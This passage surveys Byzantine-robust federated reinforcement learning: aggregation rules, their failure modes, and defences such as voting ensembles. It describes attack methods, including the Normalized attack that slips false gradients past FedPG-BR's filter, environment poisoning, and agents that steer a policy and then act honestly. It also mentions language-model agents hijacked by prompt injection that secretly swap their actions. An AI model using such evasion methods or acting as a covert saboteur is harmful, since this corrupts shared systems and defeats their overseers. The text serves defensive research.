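Differences between agents' environments matter even without attackers. *Beyond Easy Clients* (2026) cites earlier work in which averaging policies leads to a worse solution the more the environments differ. Small differences may be tolerable, since extra agents still sped up learning in slightly different environments in the experiments of *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (2025).

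Cao and Lai, in *MMPG*, apply the geometric median to agents with different rewards. Their proof requires most agents' gradients, each multiplied by the number of agents, to be close to the gradient of the group's total loss. Sampling more trajectories cannot ensure this if the agents have different goals. In their test, five agents, two of them Byzantine, each had to reach a different landmark. Summing the gradients failed, and the geometric median learned a better policy, so the method can help even when its error bound is not small.

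### Old trajectories and learned critics

An agent with a slow connection may send a gradient from trajectories collected under an earlier policy. In the left-or-right example, the gradient is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.09 at p = 0.9. If all honest agents are equally late, they all send 0.25, and a robust rule returns this outdated value. If only some are late, their gradients differ from the others in a way that looks like a difference between environments. Importance weights can correct the bias, but their variance grows as the policies become more different. Ganesh and colleagues leave delayed feedback to future work. *Asynchronous Policy Gradient Aggregation for Efficient Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends theory for asynchronous training to agents with different environments and rewards, but it is designed for efficiency rather than protection against false messages.

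In actor-critic methods, honest agents can also send wrong gradients, because a critic's estimates replace the observed rewards. Suppose turning left is worth 1 and turning right 0.8, but the shared critic estimates them at 1 and 1.1. At p = 0.5, the true gradient is 0.05 towards left, while every honest agent computes 0.025 towards right. A robust rule cannot correct an error that all honest agents share. A critic is safer as a *baseline*, a reference value for the state that the agent subtracts from the observed reward. The expected gradient then stays the same even if the critic is wrong, although a poor baseline adds noise.

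### When a policy stops producing useful data

Even with fresh trajectories and identical environments, a robust rule can prevent exploration. Suppose turning left earns 1, turning right earns 10, and the policy turns right with probability 0.001. Each of 20 honest agents collects 100 trajectories. The true gradient is 0.009 towards right, but about 90% of the agents never turn right, so each of them sends a gradient of 0.001 towards left. The median therefore moves the policy away from the better action even though no agent is malicious. The trimmed mean with b = 4 does the same in about 96% of rounds, because it drops the gradients from the few agents that found the larger reward.

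FedPG-BR's filter is designed to keep those agents' messages, but it can also let false gradients through. A single right turn produces a gradient of nearly 10, so σ and the filter's threshold are both about 10. Byzantine agents could then get false gradients a thousand times as long as the true one past the filter.

This is consistent with the theorems, because the noise here is large compared with the gradient and the floor allows training to stall. In supervised learning, a stalled model still receives the same data. In reinforcement learning, Byzantine agents could push the policy into a region where it rarely finds the better action and then behave honestly, and the data the agents collected would keep it there.

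### Attacks designed for reinforcement learning

*Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) studies an attacker that corrupts what a few agents observe, for example by buying a connected device and feeding false signals to its sensors. The attacker doesn't know the environment's rules and can change the observations only up to a fixed limit. For actor-critic training, it keeps a private critic and sends the server a separate public one, so the attack exploits the shared critic as well as the policy.

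The theorems above require agents to send gradients at the server's current parameters, but agents in this setting send their policies after several local training steps. In tests on six simulated control tasks, a few malicious agents reduced the performance of the shared policy, and their attack did more damage than simpler attacks.

*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) introduces the Normalized attack against robust aggregation rules, including FedPG-BR. Earlier optimised attacks maximise how far the server's update moves, but a large change may only make the update longer. The Normalized attack instead maximises the change in direction. The attacker takes the update the server would compute without an attack, scales it to length 1, and adds a shift against the signs of the average gradient. It chooses first the size of the shift and then the length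 of the false message to turn the server's update as far as possible.

In tests on three control tasks, this was the only attack that broke FedPG-BR. Fang and colleagues describe it as the first such attack on Byzantine-robust federated reinforcement learning, but Fan and colleagues had already designed one against their own filter in 2021. In that earlier attack, colluding agents estimated the true gradient and shifted it by about the largest amount that would pass the filter. With 3 attackers among 10 agents, this only slightly reduced performance. Fan and colleagues did not optimise the direction of the shift, which may explain why FedPG-BR withstood their attack but not the later one.

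### Voting between separately trained policies

As a defence, Fang and colleagues divide the agents into groups by a hash of their ID numbers. Each group trains its own policy with an ordinary robust rule. When the system is in use, every policy proposes an action for the current state, and the system takes the most common one. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, it takes the geometric median of the proposed actions.

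A Byzantine agent can corrupt only its own group, so false messages cannot change what the other groups explore. With discrete actions, four Byzantine agents can change at most four votes. Each changed vote can reduce the leading action's margin by two, so the decision is safe if the margin without an attack is more than eight. Twenty agents in ten groups of two meet this condition if all ten policies agree, but not if they split nine to one. With continuous actions, the distance an attack can move the chosen action is bounded if there are fewer than half as many Byzantine agents as groups.

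Both guarantees leave each policy with less data. In the running example, they need at least nine groups, so each policy learns from about two agents instead of 20. They also cover only whether the attack changes the action, not whether the action was good to begin with. In the experiments, however, the ensembles that used robust rules earned almost as much reward under attack as plain averaging did without one.

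### When Byzantine agents act in the same environment

Robust aggregation and voting protect the learned policy from false messages, but they cannot undo a harmful action in a shared environment. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team in which a fixed, unknown set of agents can secretly replace their assigned actions. The learner sees only the assigned actions, the reward and the next state. Sun and Wang suggest that this could happen in a team of language-model agents if an attacker compromised one of them by prompt injection, hiding instructions in the text it reads.

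They want policies that do well against the worst replacement the compromised agents could make, and they prove that experience alone cannot always identify such policies. Suppose that plans A and B have both earned 0.5 in every episode so far. In one situation, a compromised agent could reduce A's reward to 0 but never does, and in the other it could do the same to B. The learner sees the same data in both situations, so in at least one of them it must choose the unsafe plan at least half the time. Its worst-case reward there averages at least 0.25 per episode less than the safe plan's, or 250 less over 1,000 episodes, even though it actually earns 0.5 in every episode.

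Sun and Wang therefore split the worst-case regret into two parts. The first is the regret under the attack that actually occurs, which their algorithm limits to order H²S√(AK), up to logarithmic factors, where A is now the number of joint actions. The second is the difference between that attack and the worst possible one, and it can grow with every episode in which the attacker does less harm than it could.
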